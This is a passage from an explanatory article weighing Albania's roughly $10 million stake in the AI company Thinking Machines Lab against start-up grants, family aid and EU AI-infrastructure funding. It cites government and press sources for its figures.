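| Health and social protection | 103 billion lek | About three days |

*The farm figure comes from Këshilli i Ministrave's June 2025 decree. The number of families and the health budget come from the health minister's presentation of the 2025 budget, reported by Opinion.al.*

The stake looks most expensive when compared with the government's start-up programme. During planning, Edona Bilali, the minister responsible, told Argumentum that the programme would provide €10 million over four years. The government then spent about €8.9 million on one company in California.

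Grants would also have kept more of the money in Albania. The government pays the full cost of a project only at the earliest stage. Founders must pay 15% of the cost when testing a product and 25% when expanding a business. If the state had spent the entire $10 million on expansion grants, founders and their private backers would have had to add about 289 million lek.

These applicants also face a tougher selection process than Murati, whose company did not have to compete for 867 million lek. To ask for even 1.5 million lek, a founder has to submit a budget, a technical plan and a two-minute video, and then compete with other applicants before a commission of specialists, officials and academics.

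However, the start-up scheme might have struggled to use that much money in one year. Projects had to finish in about nine months, and the ministry's innovation programme had many vacant posts and unfinished purchases in 2025. Tripling the grants immediately would probably have meant funding weaker projects or leaving money unspent. Spreading the money over three or four years would have been more realistic.

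Algeria's state-owned telecom company took another approach and announced an $11 million fund for start-ups in AI, cybersecurity and robotics, according to the OECD's *AI Startup Fund* (2025). Such a fund can spread its money over many companies, although most of them will be far less likely than Thinking Machines Lab to become giants. Rama now also wants to create similar funds in Albania.

### Did Albania neglect its own AI infrastructure?

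In February 2026 the English-language newspaper Tirana Times criticised the gap between Albania's publicity about AI and its practical progress. *Albania’s AI Facade Cracks While Neighbors Win EU Funds* reported that Serbia and North Macedonia had won EU money for "AI Factory Antennas", national centres that connect local users to Europe's supercomputers. Albania had not, even though it had joined EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, in June 2025.

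Serbia received about €3.8 million from the EU for its centre. It planned to connect public bodies, universities and companies to larger AI centres in Greece and Italy. North Macedonia's project, Vezilka, had a total budget of around €6 million, partly from national funds and local partners. Albania's stake in Thinking Machines Lab cost about one and a half times that amount.

The newspaper mainly criticised Diella, the AI minister, and the article does not mention the stake. But the comparison is relevant because a national centre, unlike the shares, would have let Albanian start-ups and researchers train models on computers they could never afford themselves, without needing Murati's permission.

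Albania may have missed out on EU funding for reasons other than its purchase of the stake. Tirana Times listed several requirements besides national co-financing, including a credible project, technical skills and trustworthy institutions. It argued that Albania fell short on these, and cited allegations that a criminal group had gained control of AKSHI, the national IT agency. More money would not have solved that problem. Albania also joined EuroHPC only weeks after budgeting for the stake, so it had little time to prepare a bid.

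The criticism concerns the first wave of EU funding, and Albania may have won money since. The government's planned AI factory and computing centre would be natural candidates for EU support.

### How good is the case for the purchase?

The $10 million was too small a sum to transform hospitals or end poverty. A one-off payment of $160 to each family on economic aid would have been welcome, but it would not have changed their lives for long. The money could have made more of a difference to small programmes. The start-up scheme could have given far more founders a chance, and training AI specialists would have addressed a shortage that the government itself considers serious.

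Albania paid for the stake with the proceeds of confiscated assets, not taxes. This does little to answer the objection, because the state could have spent that money on start-up grants instead.

The strongest argument for buying the stake rather than funding grants is that the state can later sell the shares. If the government sold them at the price reported in November 2026, it could finance the 2025 grant scheme more than nine times over. In that case, the purchase would have delayed help for Albanian start-ups but eventually paid for much more of it.

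The larger grant budget in this argument is still hypothetical, because the government has not found a buyer for the stake or promised to spend any profit on start-ups. Judging the decision by the later valuation is also unfair to the critics, because in April 2025 the company had no product and could have lost everything. Founders who needed money that year could not wait to see how the investment turned out.

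Although the state cannot sell grants, they can also bring a return, because successful companies pay taxes and employ people. In his 2026 speech to grant winners, Rama said that the start-up programme had led to 42 products on the market and that one company it had supported now had 50,000 customers in the United States (Albanian Government, 2026). He did not say how much tax these businesses paid or how many would have succeeded without a grant, so the return on the grants cannot be compared with the return on the shares.

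**The government doubled start-up grants in 2026**, so buying the stake did not force it to abandon Albanian founders. But Scan TV's *300 million lek grant for startups in 2026* reported an initial budget no larger than the previous year's. Rama said that higher revenue than expected had made the extra money available.

The increase also supports the critics' case, because the programme found good uses for another €3 million as soon as the money was available, and the stake had cost almost three times that. Applicants in 2025 may also have missed out for lack of funding, although Rama's remarks were about the 2026 round.

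The purchase was a defensible investment but a questionable way to support innovation in Albania. The government could have made a much stronger case for it by promising in advance to put any profit into the start-up programme.
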